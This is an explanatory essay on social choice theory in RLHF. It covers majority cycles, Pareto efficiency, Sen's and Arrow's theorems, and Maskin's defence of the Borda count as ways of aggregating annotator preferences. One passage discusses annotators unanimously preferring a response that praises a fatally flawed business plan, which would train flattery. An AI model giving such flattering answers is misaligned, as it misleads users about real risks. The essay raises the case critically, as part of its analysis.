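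A high agreement cost also doesn't prove that there is a Condorcet cycle. The five-annotator profile has no cycle, but when the features distinguish all three responses, its agreement cost is about 0.11 per comparison, roughly twice that of the 2/3 cycle. This is because the agreement cost measures any departure from the Bradley-Terry model, and cycles are only one kind. The results for Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench therefore show that a single reward fits people's pooled judgments imperfectly, but not how often those judgments form cycles.

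### Counting actual cycles

Majority cycles occur in practice. Liu and colleagues cite an example that Kurrild-Klitgaard published in 2001, but one example does not show how common cycles are.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) counts cycles directly, with evaluation metrics as the voters instead of people. It uses HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. The benchmark records several metrics for each model, including accuracy, running time and output length, and each metric ranks the models. The formal logic questions produce a cycle: GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

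They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This sounds as if cycles were the normal case, but they searched every set of three metrics out of six and every set of three models. With 22 models, that allows about 30,000 combinations per subject, and one cycle among them was enough for the subject to count. When they instead tested fixed sets of models and metrics, the majority relation was transitive in 93.7% of 198,702 profiles, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. The gap widened with the number of models:

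| Models ranked by three metrics | Transitive, HELM MMLU | Transitive, random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 14.2% |

These rates are slightly inflated because four of the six metrics in this test were variants of accuracy. Three accuracy metrics alone never produced a cycle. With one accuracy metric, running time and output length, 80.8% of profiles were transitive. On another benchmark suite, OpenML, Gordienko and colleagues ranked seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The majority relation was transitive on 40 of 80 datasets, and one classifier beat each of the others by majority on 61. So 21 datasets had a Condorcet winner but no full majority ranking.

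Real rankings form fewer cycles than random ones when the annotators' preferences share some structure. Suppose annotators all see three responses as running from brief to detailed, and each likes a response less the further it is from her own ideal length. Then nobody ranks the middle response last. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked, and with an odd number of annotators they never produce a cycle. The cyclic profile is not single-peaked, because P, Q and R each come last among the three for one annotator.

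How often metrics produce cycles is a poor guide to how often people's preferences do, but a better guide to how often cycles occur in constitutional AI, where each principle acts as a voter. Principles, like metrics, are few and often chosen because they represent competing goals. Helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, may conflict much as accuracy and speed do.

For human annotators, a developer can measure the rate on her own prompts. Several people need to rank the same three or more responses to each prompt, since two responses cannot form a cycle. The win-counting formula then gives the number of cycles, and random rankings of the same size provide a baseline. She should also check whether the cycles are accidents of who happened to answer. If a population is evenly split between X and Y, a panel of three will favour X by at least 2–1 half the time, so a cycle of 2–1 results is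 weak evidence about the population, while a cycle of 200–100 results is strong evidence.

Resampling the annotators and repeating the count gives a more exact answer. Gordienko and colleagues did this with exam questions, for profiles whose original majority ranking was transitive. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the resamples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. The check also needs repeating after training, because shifting a model towards high-reward responses can raise or lower the share of triples that form a cycle, as Dong and colleagues show.

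### What to do with a cycle

A developer who finds a cycle can break it, score through it, or randomise over it.

Breaking a cycle means overriding at least one majority so that the rest form a ranking. In the cyclic profile, P's win over Q is part of both three-response cycles, so reversing it removes both and leaves Q > R > S > P. Kemeny's rule, which returns the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences, makes this choice. If S were removed, P, Q and R would be in symmetrical positions, and nothing in the rankings would favour one way of breaking the cycle over another.

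Scoring through the cycle means giving each response a number based on all its comparisons and ranking by that number. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry reward do this whether or not they have checked for cycles. On the cyclic profile, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for R, 0.17 for Q, −0.17 for P and −0.53 for S. The ranking, R > Q > P > S, overrides three of the six majority preferences, while breaking the cycle overrode one. R comes first largely because all three annotators prefer it to S.

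Randomising avoids naming a single winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that any deterministic target has to break the cycle somewhere, while a lottery can spread its probability over the responses in the cycle. For the cyclic profile, the maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin, gives P, Q and R a probability of one third each and never returns S.

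## Requiring Pareto efficiency: what it guarantees and where it misleads

Breaking a cycle means overruling some majority, but it never requires overruling a preference that everyone shares. In the cyclic profile, all three annotators prefer R to S, and in the five-annotator profile, all five prefer B to C. Pareto efficiency requires the collective result to respect such unanimous preferences. It has several versions, and a policy can satisfy one and fail another.

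### Versions for rankings

So far, Pareto efficiency has meant only that if everyone prefers X to Y, the result must not favour Y. A rule that declares every response tied would pass that test, so economists usually require more. Under weak Pareto, if every annotator strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must place X strictly above Y. Under strong Pareto, X must also rank strictly above Y if every annotator finds X at least as good and at least one strictly prefers it. The version of strong Pareto in Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) also requires a tie when every annotator is indifferent between X and Y.

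The difference between weak and strong Pareto matters once the form lets annotators mark ties. If four of the five annotators called B and C equally good and one preferred B, strong Pareto would require ranking B above C, but weak Pareto would not constrain their order.

If annotators can mark two responses as incomparable, the exact wording of strong Pareto matters. Many well-known writers state it with "not worse" in place of "at least as good". Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* points out that this wording is more demanding when some options are incomparable, and that it leads to cycles. Suppose one annotator ranks only X over Y, another only Y over Z and another only Z over X, and each calls every other pair incomparable. Nobody opposes any of these three preferences, so the "not worse" wording puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. The "at least as good" wording requires nothing here, because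 calling two responses incomparable does not mean that either is at least as good as the other.

### Versions for lotteries

A policy gives each response a probability instead of a rank, so it needs its own versions of Pareto efficiency. Ex post efficiency requires that if everyone prefers X to Y, Y gets probability zero. In the five-annotator profile, the policy must never return C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that X get at least as much probability as Y. A policy could then return B and C half the time each, although every annotator would rather have B every time.

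Another version compares whole lotteries. One lottery stochastically dominates another for an annotator if, for every k, it is at least as likely to return one of her top k responses, and for some k it is more likely. Equivalently, it has a higher expected utility under every utility function that fits her ranking, so the comparison needs only ordinal information. A lottery is efficient in this sense if no other lottery is at least as good for every annotator and better for at least one. In the five-annotator profile, this again excludes any lottery that can return C, since moving C's probability to B improves the lottery for everyone. Any mixture of A and B is efficient, because a shift towards A hurts two annotators and a shift towards B hurts three.

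On other profiles, the stochastic-dominance version is stricter than ex post efficiency. Suppose four annotators rank the responses K, L, M and N, from best to worst, as KMLN, KNLM, LMKN and LNKM. The annotators don't unanimously prefer any response to another, so ex post efficiency allows a coin flip between M and N. The stochastic-dominance version rules that flip out, because it gives every annotator their second or last choice, while a flip between K and L gives them their first or third.

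Here is how three policies for the five-annotator profile fare:

| Policy | Ex post | Kim and colleagues | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 40%, C 0% | passes | passes | passes |
| A 38%, B 51%, C 11% | fails | passes | fails |
| A 19%, B 26%, C 55% | fails | fails | fails |

The 60–40 policy picks an annotator at random and returns her favourite response. The other two policies come from Bradley-Terry training at β = 1, starting from different base models. If the base model produces all three responses equally often, the trained policy returns C 11% of the time. If the base model produces C ten times as often as A or B, the trained policy returns C 55% of the time.

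Training with a KL penalty leaves C some probability whenever the base model gave it any, because an exponential is never zero. Kim and colleagues' listing of RLHF as Pareto efficient applies to RLHF without the penalty, which always returns the response with the highest Borda score. A developer who keeps the penalty can only require that C become rare, and has to decide how rare.

### How a series of majority votes can go wrong

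Suppose a developer wants one winner from P, Q, R and S. The three annotators of the cyclic profile vote on two responses at a time, and the winner of each vote faces the next response. They start with Q and R, and Q wins 2–1. P then beats Q 2–1, and S beats P 2–1. The procedure returns S, although all three annotators prefer R to S. Everyone voted honestly and a majority backed each step, but R was eliminated in the first vote, so they never voted between R and S.

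Sequential majority voting can select S when everyone prefers R to S only if the majority preferences contain a cycle, because a Condorcet winner survives every vote in any order. If no pair is tied, it also takes at least four responses: R, S, one that knocks R out and one that S beats. The last two must be different because any majority that prefers S to a response also prefers R to that response. In the cyclic profile, only one of the 12 possible voting orders makes S the winner.

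Knockout tournaments between model outputs have the same weakness. With 16 responses, a knockout takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, because it never compares most of the losers with the eventual winner. S cannot win a four-response knockout, because it would have to win two rounds and P is the only response it can beat. But if the developer adds four paraphrases of P, S can win an eight-response knockout by meeting a version of P in every round. In the other half of the bracket, Q knocks out R and then loses to another version of P, which S beats in the final.

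If a single judge gives each response a fixed score and the higher score wins, the order of comparisons doesn't affect the result. When several annotators, principles or judge models vote on each pair, the order can matter, and the winner may be a response that every voter ranks below another. The developer can fix this by comparing the winner with every response it has not yet been compared with. If all the voters prefer one of these, it replaces the winner and the check starts again. The process must end because unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle.

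### How little the criterion decides

Pareto efficiency leaves much undecided. It excludes three of the six possible rankings in the five-annotator profile and 12 of the 24 in the cyclic profile. Even a rule that copies one annotator's ranking and ignores everyone else satisfies the weak version.

The criterion applies to even fewer comparisons when there are many annotators. Suppose that 95% of people prefer X to Y and the developer draws a panel at random. A panel of 5 is unanimous 77% of the time, a panel of 20 is unanimous 36% of the time, and a panel of 100 is unanimous less than 1% of the time. Labeling mistakes also make unanimity rarer. If everyone prefers X but each annotator presses the wrong button 2% of the time, a panel of 100 is unanimous only 13% of the time.

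A developer with a large panel could lower the threshold from 100% to 95%. This relaxed condition can contradict itself, because large majorities can form cycles, but only if there are at least 20 responses. Every annotator's ranking must disagree with at least one step of a cycle, so the average support per step in a cycle of k responses is at most (k − 1)/k, which is below 95% when k is less than 20.

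Defenders of the criterion can reply that it is a minimum requirement, and that failing it is therefore informative. A developer whose rule puts C above B in the five-annotator profile cannot call the result a compromise, because no annotator benefits from it. Trained reward models can fail the criterion, so it is worth checking. The criterion also rules out more when the voters are a few principles, because they are unanimous more often than a large panel.

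### Unanimity against individual rights

Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows that Pareto efficiency can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. In its example, there are two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

- Prude ranks "nobody" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last. He would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it.
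- Lewd ranks "Prude reads" first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody" last. He would like the book, but he would like Prude's discomfort even more.

Suppose Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide whether to read the book himself or leave it unread. Prude prefers "nobody" to "Prude reads", so his right excludes "Prude reads". Lewd prefers "Lewd reads" to "nobody", so his right excludes "nobody". Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so Pareto efficiency excludes "Lewd reads". No outcome remains.

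Both rights here involve the outcome "nobody", but a similar profile produces the same conflict when the rights involve four separate outcomes. Let Ann have the right to decide between X and Y, and Ben between Z and W. Ann ranks W > X > Y > Z and Ben ranks Y > Z > W > X. Ann's right excludes Y and Ben's excludes W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so Pareto efficiency excludes X and Z. If the two rights cover the same pair and Ann and Ben disagree about it, their rights exclude both outcomes. Any other outcomes can go at the bottom of both rankings, where Pareto efficiency excludes them. So no rule that accepts every profile can satisfy Pareto efficiency and also give two people one such right each.

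*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies this theorem to RLHF. Mishra's example of a private matter is a person's own standard of harmlessness, such as which stereotypes a system should avoid. Mishra concludes that democratic training can respect the private preferences of at most one annotator, and that no model trained this way can be aligned with everyone. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

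Mishra's worked example needs a correction. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) it has a complicated agenda that fits neither label. The first annotator ranks 3 > 1 > 2 and has the right to decide between statements 1 and 3, which excludes statement 1. The second ranks 2 > 3 > 1 and has the right to decide between statements 2 and 3, which excludes statement 3. Mishra describes this as an inconsistency, but statement 2 remains, and Pareto efficiency does not exclude it because it is the second annotator's first choice. If the second annotator had ranked 1 > 2 > 3 instead, both would prefer statement 1 to statement 2, so Pareto efficiency would exclude statement 2 and no statement would remain.

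The conclusion is also too strong. The theorem shows that every rule fails on some profile, but a rule could still work on most profiles. The conflict depends on people caring about each other's private choices. If Prude minded only what he read himself, Lewd could have the book and nobody would object. A chatbot can give different users different answers, so it can leave many such choices to the user.

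Still, RLHF annotators mostly judge answers to prompts that other people wrote, so their comparisons include many opinions about what others should read. Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, which both prefer to Lewd reading it, but annotators cannot make such a deal with users they never meet.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin argues that a unanimous preference may be no reason to act. In his example, a poor country has to decide whether to accept a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Everyone favours the bridge, but one group does so because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward, while the rest expect it to bring a little convenience and leave intact a way of life they value. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on the choice but not on the reasons for it.

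Suppose each group assigns a value of 1 to the outcome it hopes for, 0 to the other outcome, and 0.5 to having no bridge. Each thinks its favoured outcome is 80% likely if the bridge is built, so each values the bridge at 0.8 and wants it. But they cannot both be right. If everyone knew what the bridge would do, one group would value it at 0 and oppose it. If both groups adopted the average of their forecasts, 50%, they would both value the bridge at 0.5 and have no reason to prefer it to having no bridge.

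Annotators could agree in the same way on a response that recommends the bridge, and the comparison data would show only that everyone chose it. To find out why, the developer would have to ask annotators about their forecasts and their values separately.

Spurious unanimity also causes problems for any decision-maker that tries to derive its probabilities and values from other people's. Mongin describes a theorem about a decision-maker who maximises expected utility on behalf of people who differ in both. Under certain technical conditions, a decision-maker that satisfies weak Pareto must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's values, and none can satisfy strong Pareto. Applying Pareto efficiency only where people agree on both the probabilities and the values avoids this result.

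Even the restricted condition can mislead when people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew white answers "odd", because the other ball was probably black. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even and their unanimous answer is wrong, although each answered reasonably. With these numbers this happens in only 1% of trials, and letting the two hear each other's answers would correct it.

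Mongin extends the argument to cases in which nobody disagrees about the facts. For example, two annotators might both favor a chatbot response that is blunt and brief, one because it is blunt and despite its brevity, the other because it is brief and despite its bluntness. On Mongin's view, their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because a developer would have to side with one annotator's reasons. This is less convincing than the bridge example, because no further information would change either annotator's mind.

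### Flattering and harmful answers

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan with a fatal flaw, and all five annotators prefer a response that praises the plan to one that points out the flaw. Every rule that satisfies weak Pareto then ranks the praise above the warning, and adding more annotators with the same preference doesn't change that.

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) rejects the Pareto principle as "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what people prefer to what is good. He thinks one should either link people's preferences to what should come about, as democracy does, or link each person's good to the general good. Mongin illustrates the gap between preference and good with a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better on the whole.

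Annotators can also agree on a response that harms someone who has no vote. Five annotators may all be well informed and still enjoy a response that defames a sixth person. The developer can add annotators who represent the people affected, or remove such responses before anyone ranks them. Pareto efficiency can still apply to the responses that remain.

One proposal for dealing with flattery is to count only "laundered" preferences, the ones people would have after correction. Adler (2016) explains in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that satisfying someone's actual preferences is not enough to benefit her. A plausible theory of well-being would use the preferences she would have if she were rational, well informed and self-interested. Annotators who knew that the flaw would bankrupt the user would probably prefer the response that mentioned it. Better information would also end the spurious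 agreement about the bridge, since the two groups would then disagree openly.

The main drawback is that nobody can observe laundered preferences, so they have to be estimated. A developer who is allowed to replace what annotators said with what they would have said can easily slip in their own opinions. Showing annotators the missing facts and asking them again is safer, but it makes each comparison more expensive and corrects only mistakes of fact. An annotator who knows about the flaw and still thinks kindness matters more will choose the praise again.

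The right correction also depends on what the preferences are for. Adler would count only self-interested preferences when they measure a person's well-being, but only impartial ones when they express moral views. A user who rates an answer to her own question fits the well-being case, while a contractor who decides what a chatbot should tell strangers is closer to the moral case. The same choice between two responses might therefore need a different correction depending on who made it.

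Laundering may also leave people in disagreement. Adler considers a group of idealised moral advisers who might hold any combination of rankings over three or more options, and allows the collective ranking to leave some pairs unranked. He requires the aggregation rule to be Pareto efficient, to treat the advisers equally, and to rank any two options using only the advisers' rankings of those two. The one rule that meets these conditions ranks one option above another only when the advisers are unanimous. On the five-annotator profile, it would rank B above C and leave A unranked against both.

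## Choosing which of Arrow's conditions to give up

Adler's rule leaves some pairs of responses unranked, which a reward function cannot do. Arrow's theorem constrains any rule that must rank every pair and may compare X with Y only by how annotators rank X against Y.

### The theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions:

- Unrestricted profiles: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings.
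- Collective ordering: the result is itself a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if every annotator strictly prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every annotator ranks X against Y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of X against Y is the same in both.
- No dictator: there is no annotator whose strict preferences always become the collective's, whatever the others prefer.

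No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more responses and a finite number of annotators (at least two). Majority rule meets all five when there are two responses, but with more it fails only the collective ordering condition, as the cyclic profile shows.

Most familiar voting rules break IIA. The Borda count gives a response one point for each response that an annotator ranks below it. If the annotators in the five-annotator profile compare only A and B, A wins 3–2. With C included, B beats A by 7 points to 6. Arrow kept the set of responses fixed, so a strict test of IIA has to move C instead of removing it. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, treats an absent candidate as one that everybody ranks last, which produces the same reversal:

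| Rankings | A | B | C | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three A > B > C, two B > C > A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B > A > C |
| Three A > B > C, two B > A > C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A > B > C |

No annotator has changed her mind about A and B, but their collective order has changed.

(Statisticians use the same name for a property of the Luce model, that the odds of one person choosing X over Y don't depend on what else is on offer. The Bradley-Terry fit builds on that model and still violates Arrow's condition.)

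### Why the conditions conflict

Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions. The proof is about groups of annotators who can force a result under that rule. A group is decisive for X over Y if the rule ranks X above Y whenever all its members prefer X to Y, whatever everyone else prefers.

A group that can decide the order of one pair of responses can decide the order of every pair. Suppose the aggregate ranking places X above Y whenever everyone in the group prefers X to Y and everyone outside it prefers Y to X. Consider any profile in which all the members prefer X to a third response, Z. We can then move Y between X and Z in the members' rankings and above both in everyone else's.

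- X ranks above Y, because the group gets its way when everyone else disagrees.
- Y ranks above Z, because all annotators now prefer Y to Z (Pareto efficiency).
- X therefore ranks above Z (transitivity).
- Moving Y changed nobody's order of X and Z, so X also ranked above Z in the original profile (IIA).

The group is therefore decisive for X over Z. A symmetric argument shows that it is also decisive for Z over Y, and repeating the two arguments extends the result to every pair.

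Next, any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts. Let the members of one part rank P > Q > R, the members of the other Q > R > P, and everyone outside the group R > P > Q. These are the rankings from the cyclic profile with S removed.

- Q ranks above R, because the whole group prefers Q to R.
- If Q also ranks above P, the part with Q > R > P has won against everyone else. It would win on that pair in any profile with the same preferences between Q and P (IIA), so its power spreads to every pair.
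- If Q does not rank above P, then P is at least as high as Q (completeness), and P ranks above R (transitivity). Only the part with P > Q > R prefers P to R, so by the same reasoning (IIA) that part is decisive on every pair.

All the annotators together are a decisive group (Pareto efficiency). Shrinking that group again and again leaves one person, who is a dictator.

### Weakening transitivity

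The spreading step chains together only strict preferences, but the shrinking step may chain a tie with a strict preference. A developer could therefore block the proof by requiring transitivity only for strict preferences in the collective ranking. The ranking could then place B above C while A tied with both.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that requiring only strict preference to be transitive, while keeping Arrow's other conditions, leads to an oligarchy. Some group of annotators is decisive, meaning that it gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can prevent the collective from ranking Y above X if she prefers X. Any two decisive groups must overlap, and their overlap is also decisive, so there is one smallest decisive group. If one of its members could be overruled, the people who overruled her would form a decisive group without her. The overlap between the two groups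 would then be decisive but smaller than the smallest decisive group, which is impossible.

If all annotators count equally, the oligarchy includes all of them. The rule then ranks only the pairs on which annotators are unanimous and ties the rest. In the cyclic profile, it ranks R above S and ties the other five pairs. A reward function could not represent even this result, because R and S both tie with the other two options and would therefore need equal rewards.

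A developer who needs a single winner could settle for acyclicity, which rules out only cycles of strict preference. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that some annotator still has a veto if the rule also meets positive responsiveness, which requires X to move ahead of Y when the two are tied and one annotator shifts towards X.

Giving up positive responsiveness widens the choice of rules slightly. Suppose a rule ranks one response above another if at least four of five annotators prefer it, and calls every other pair a tie. With four or fewer responses, this rule has no cycles and nobody has a veto. With five, it produces a cycle if each annotator has a different rotation of the same ranking, because each response then beats the next 4–1 and the last beats the first 4–1. A language model can always produce another response, and in general n responses are enough for a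 cycle among n annotators under any threshold short of unanimity.

### Leaving pairs unranked

Giving up completeness means that the collective ranking can leave some pairs unranked. John Weymark proved in 1984 that requiring the ranking to be transitive but not complete also leads to an oligarchy. If the rule treats everyone equally, the oligarchy again includes everyone, which gives the unanimity rule that Adler reached.

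Training a reward model fills the gaps in an incomplete ranking anyway. If a developer fits the model only to the unanimous comparison, B over C, the data don't constrain A's reward, which then depends on how the model generalises from other prompts. The trained policy still returns A with some probability that no annotator's ranking influenced. A ranking with gaps is more useful for ruling out responses or finding prompts where people need to decide further.

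### Dropping Pareto efficiency

Flattery and spurious unanimity are reasons to doubt Pareto efficiency, but dropping it does little to solve Arrow's problem. Suppose we replace it with the weaker requirement that, for any X and Y, some profile leads the rule to rank X at least as high as Y. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that the rule then either has a dictator, ties everything, or has an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences the collective ranking always reverses.

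If pairs need not be open, the developer can also impose a fixed ranking. This can be sensible for part of the ranking. She might decide that a refusal always ranks above working instructions for a bomb, whatever annotators say. But if she leaves at least three responses to the annotators and wants unanimous preferences among them to count, IIA again makes one annotator a dictator over how those responses are ranked.

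### Ruling out some profiles

Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires a result for every profile, including those that never occur. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that responses can be placed on a shared line where each annotator likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. With an odd number of annotators, the median annotator's favourite is then the Condorcet winner, and majority rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

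The five-annotator profile is single-peaked if the responses are ordered A, B, C. Three annotators rank A first and two rank B first, so the median annotator's favourite is A, which is also the Condorcet winner.

Amartya Sen found a weaker condition in 1966 that also guarantees a transitive majority ranking. Every set of three responses must include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. The cyclic profile violates this condition because P, Q and R are each ranked first by someone, in the middle by someone and last by someone.

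How often real rankings are single-peaked depends on what people are comparing. Gordienko and colleagues tested HELM MMLU, treating metrics as the voters, and found that the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, about 41%. They argue that requiring a benchmark to handle every conceivable profile is unreasonable, because metrics trade off against each other in known ways. For people, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites deliberative opinion polls, whose results are consistent with the idea that discussion brings preferences closer to single-peakedness by focusing participants on one shared dimension. Annotators usually work alone, so they don't get this benefit.

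Even when majority rule produces a ranking for most profiles, the developer needs a plan for the others. She could use majority rule where it produces a ranking and a fallback, such as the Borda count, where it doesn't. This combined rule covers every profile, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate IIA. But two profiles can violate IIA only if at least one of them has no majority ranking.

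A developer can also keep IIA and ask annotators for ratings instead of rankings. If the ratings were comparable between people, she could total the ratings for X and for Y and compare the two totals, without considering any other response. It may not be possible to obtain such ratings.

### Weakening independence

Giving up IIA allows the Borda count and many other rules, and the question is then how much the ranking of two responses may depend on other responses. Maskin starts from the best argument for IIA, that it prevents vote splitting. In his example, modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 35% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. Under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, Trump wins, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters ranked him last, Kasich would win. A rule that satisfies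 IIA cannot reverse Trump and Kasich in this way, because no voter has changed how they rank the two.

Maskin thinks IIA is stronger than it needs to be for this purpose. It also prevents a rule from using what a ranking reveals about the strength of someone's preferences. He proposes a weaker condition, which requires the collective ranking of X and Y to be the same in two profiles if each annotator ranks X and Y the same way in both and has the same number of responses between them in both.

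The number of responses ranked between X and Y matters because it is evidence of how far apart X and Y are for that annotator. Take any three levels of liking, high, medium and low, and suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three responses, so she considers every assignment of levels to responses equally likely. If an annotator ranks X > Z > Y, the gap between X and Y runs from high to low. If the annotator ranks X > Y > Z, it runs only from high to medium. The expected gap is therefore larger when Z is in between. If liking is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for example, the expected gap is 0.5 with Z in between and 0.25 otherwise. In the five-annotator profile, the two annotators who prefer B to A rank C in between, so their expected gaps add up to 1. The three who prefer A rank nothing in between, so theirs add up to 0.75.

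Maskin does not assume that rules should add up such gaps but derives this from other conditions. In an example with six annotators, two rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A and two rank C > A > B. A rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike must tie the three responses. If it put A above B, symmetry would also put B above C and C above A, creating a cycle. In this profile, four annotators rank A directly above B and two rank B two places above A. By Maskin's condition, A and B must also tie in any other profile with the same gaps between them, such as four annotators with A > B > C and two with B > C > A.

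If additional support always breaks a tie, A therefore needs support from more than two-thirds of the annotators to beat B when the rest rank B > C > A. In the five-annotator profile, A has 60% support, so B ranks above A.

In the full theorem, which covers all profiles, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the weaker independence condition, equal treatment of annotators and of responses, positive responsiveness, continuity and ranking consistency. Ranking consistency means that if separate groups of annotators all produce the same collective ranking without ties, the top response in that ranking must also come first when the groups are combined.

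### How much Maskin's theorem supports Borda

Ranking consistency is a mild condition, but the theorem does not hold without it. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules other than the Borda count for three candidates that satisfy Maskin's independence condition, Pareto efficiency, equal treatment and positive responsiveness. These rules agree with the Borda count on the kinds of rankings in the six-annotator example, so they also put B above A in the five-annotator profile.

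Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, whereas annotation projects have a finite number. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by also requiring that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finite groups and more than three candidates.

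The assumption that the responses are indistinguishable in advance is harder to accept when they come from a language model. All five annotators place C directly below B, as they might if C were a copy of B with a typo. In that case, C's position between B and A is no evidence that the two annotators who prefer B do so strongly. Maskin defends the assumption by imagining that society chooses its rule before knowing the alternatives. This defense works if a developer's sampling treats all kinds of response alike, but not if the base model tends to produce many variants of one answer and few of another.

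Maskin also claims that his condition rules out spoilers, which he defines as candidates who change the result when some voters move them from last place to first. His condition does prevent this, because such a move doesn't change the number of candidates ranked between the other two. But it still allows the order of A and B in the result to reverse when C moves to the middle of two rankings, as in the table above.

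### Does the theorem bind AI training?

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems with everyone through RLHF while respecting democratic norms. The stronger claim, that universal alignment is impossible, rests on Sen's theorem about individual rights. In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank response 1 > 2 > 3, 45% rank 2 > 3 > 1 and 25% rank 3 > 1 > 2. Plurality rule selects response 2, which has the most first places, not response 1 as Mishra states. Response 1 wins under instant runoff, which eliminates response 3 and transfers its votes. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, although Mishra states that majority rule selects response 2.

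The example still shows that reasonable rules disagree, which supports Mishra's advice that developers disclose the rule they use, but not that democratic training is impossible. Mishra describes democratic norms as treating each annotator equally. The Borda count does this, respects unanimous preferences, and always returns a ranking. Arrow's theorem excludes it only because it violates IIA, and Mishra gives no separate argument that democracy requires IIA.

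Conitzer and colleagues conclude more narrowly that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoers requires weakening IIA. This fits the theorems better but is slightly too strong. Majority rule avoids all three and still satisfies IIA when preferences are single-peaked, as does the four-out-of-five rule when there are at most four responses. Neither exception helps a developer much when annotators disagree along several dimensions and the model keeps producing new responses.

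Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, might not even apply to language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. It cites Dai and Fleisig, who point out that a model's outputs form a vast, structured space and that the model changes as developers collect data.

Arrow's theorem applies whenever there are three responses that annotators might rank in any order, however many responses there are in total. Limiting the possible rankings could help, but the common linear model that Dong and colleagues mention doesn't limit them enough. In that model, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. If the feature vectors of three responses don't lie on a straight line, each of the six possible rankings results from some choice of weights, so the theorem applies to those three.

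Developers who use standard RLHF have already given up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), whether or not they meant to. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks alternatives in Borda order, and Borda violates IIA.

### Independence when the set of responses is open-ended

In an election, the ballot fixes the list of candidates. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a language model has no such list. The alternatives could be a few sampled responses, every possible response, or even every possible setting of the model's parameters.

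This makes IIA more attractive. Annotators see C only because the developer happened to sample it, and it would be odd if that accident determined whether A or B ranks higher. Adding an option often reverses the order of two others in benchmarks that average ranks, which amounts to a Borda count. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on a subject, averaged their ranks on accuracy, time and output length, and then added one more model. On questions about world history, adding Llama-2 reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

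The open-ended set of responses also makes IIA harder to satisfy. Majority rule satisfies it, but each new response can create a cycle. Single-peaked preferences prevent such cycles, but they become less likely as the set grows because a single response that doesn't fit the shared ordering is enough to violate the condition.

A developer can at least control how response pairs are sampled, which affects the result. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, the link between preference training and the Borda count assumes a particular way of sampling pairs, and oversampling some kinds of response changes the implicit voting rule. In the five-annotator profile, suppose the developer samples both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks B above A if C makes up more than 20% of the samples, and A above B if C makes up less. If the developer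 never compares B with C, A comes first, with B and C tied.

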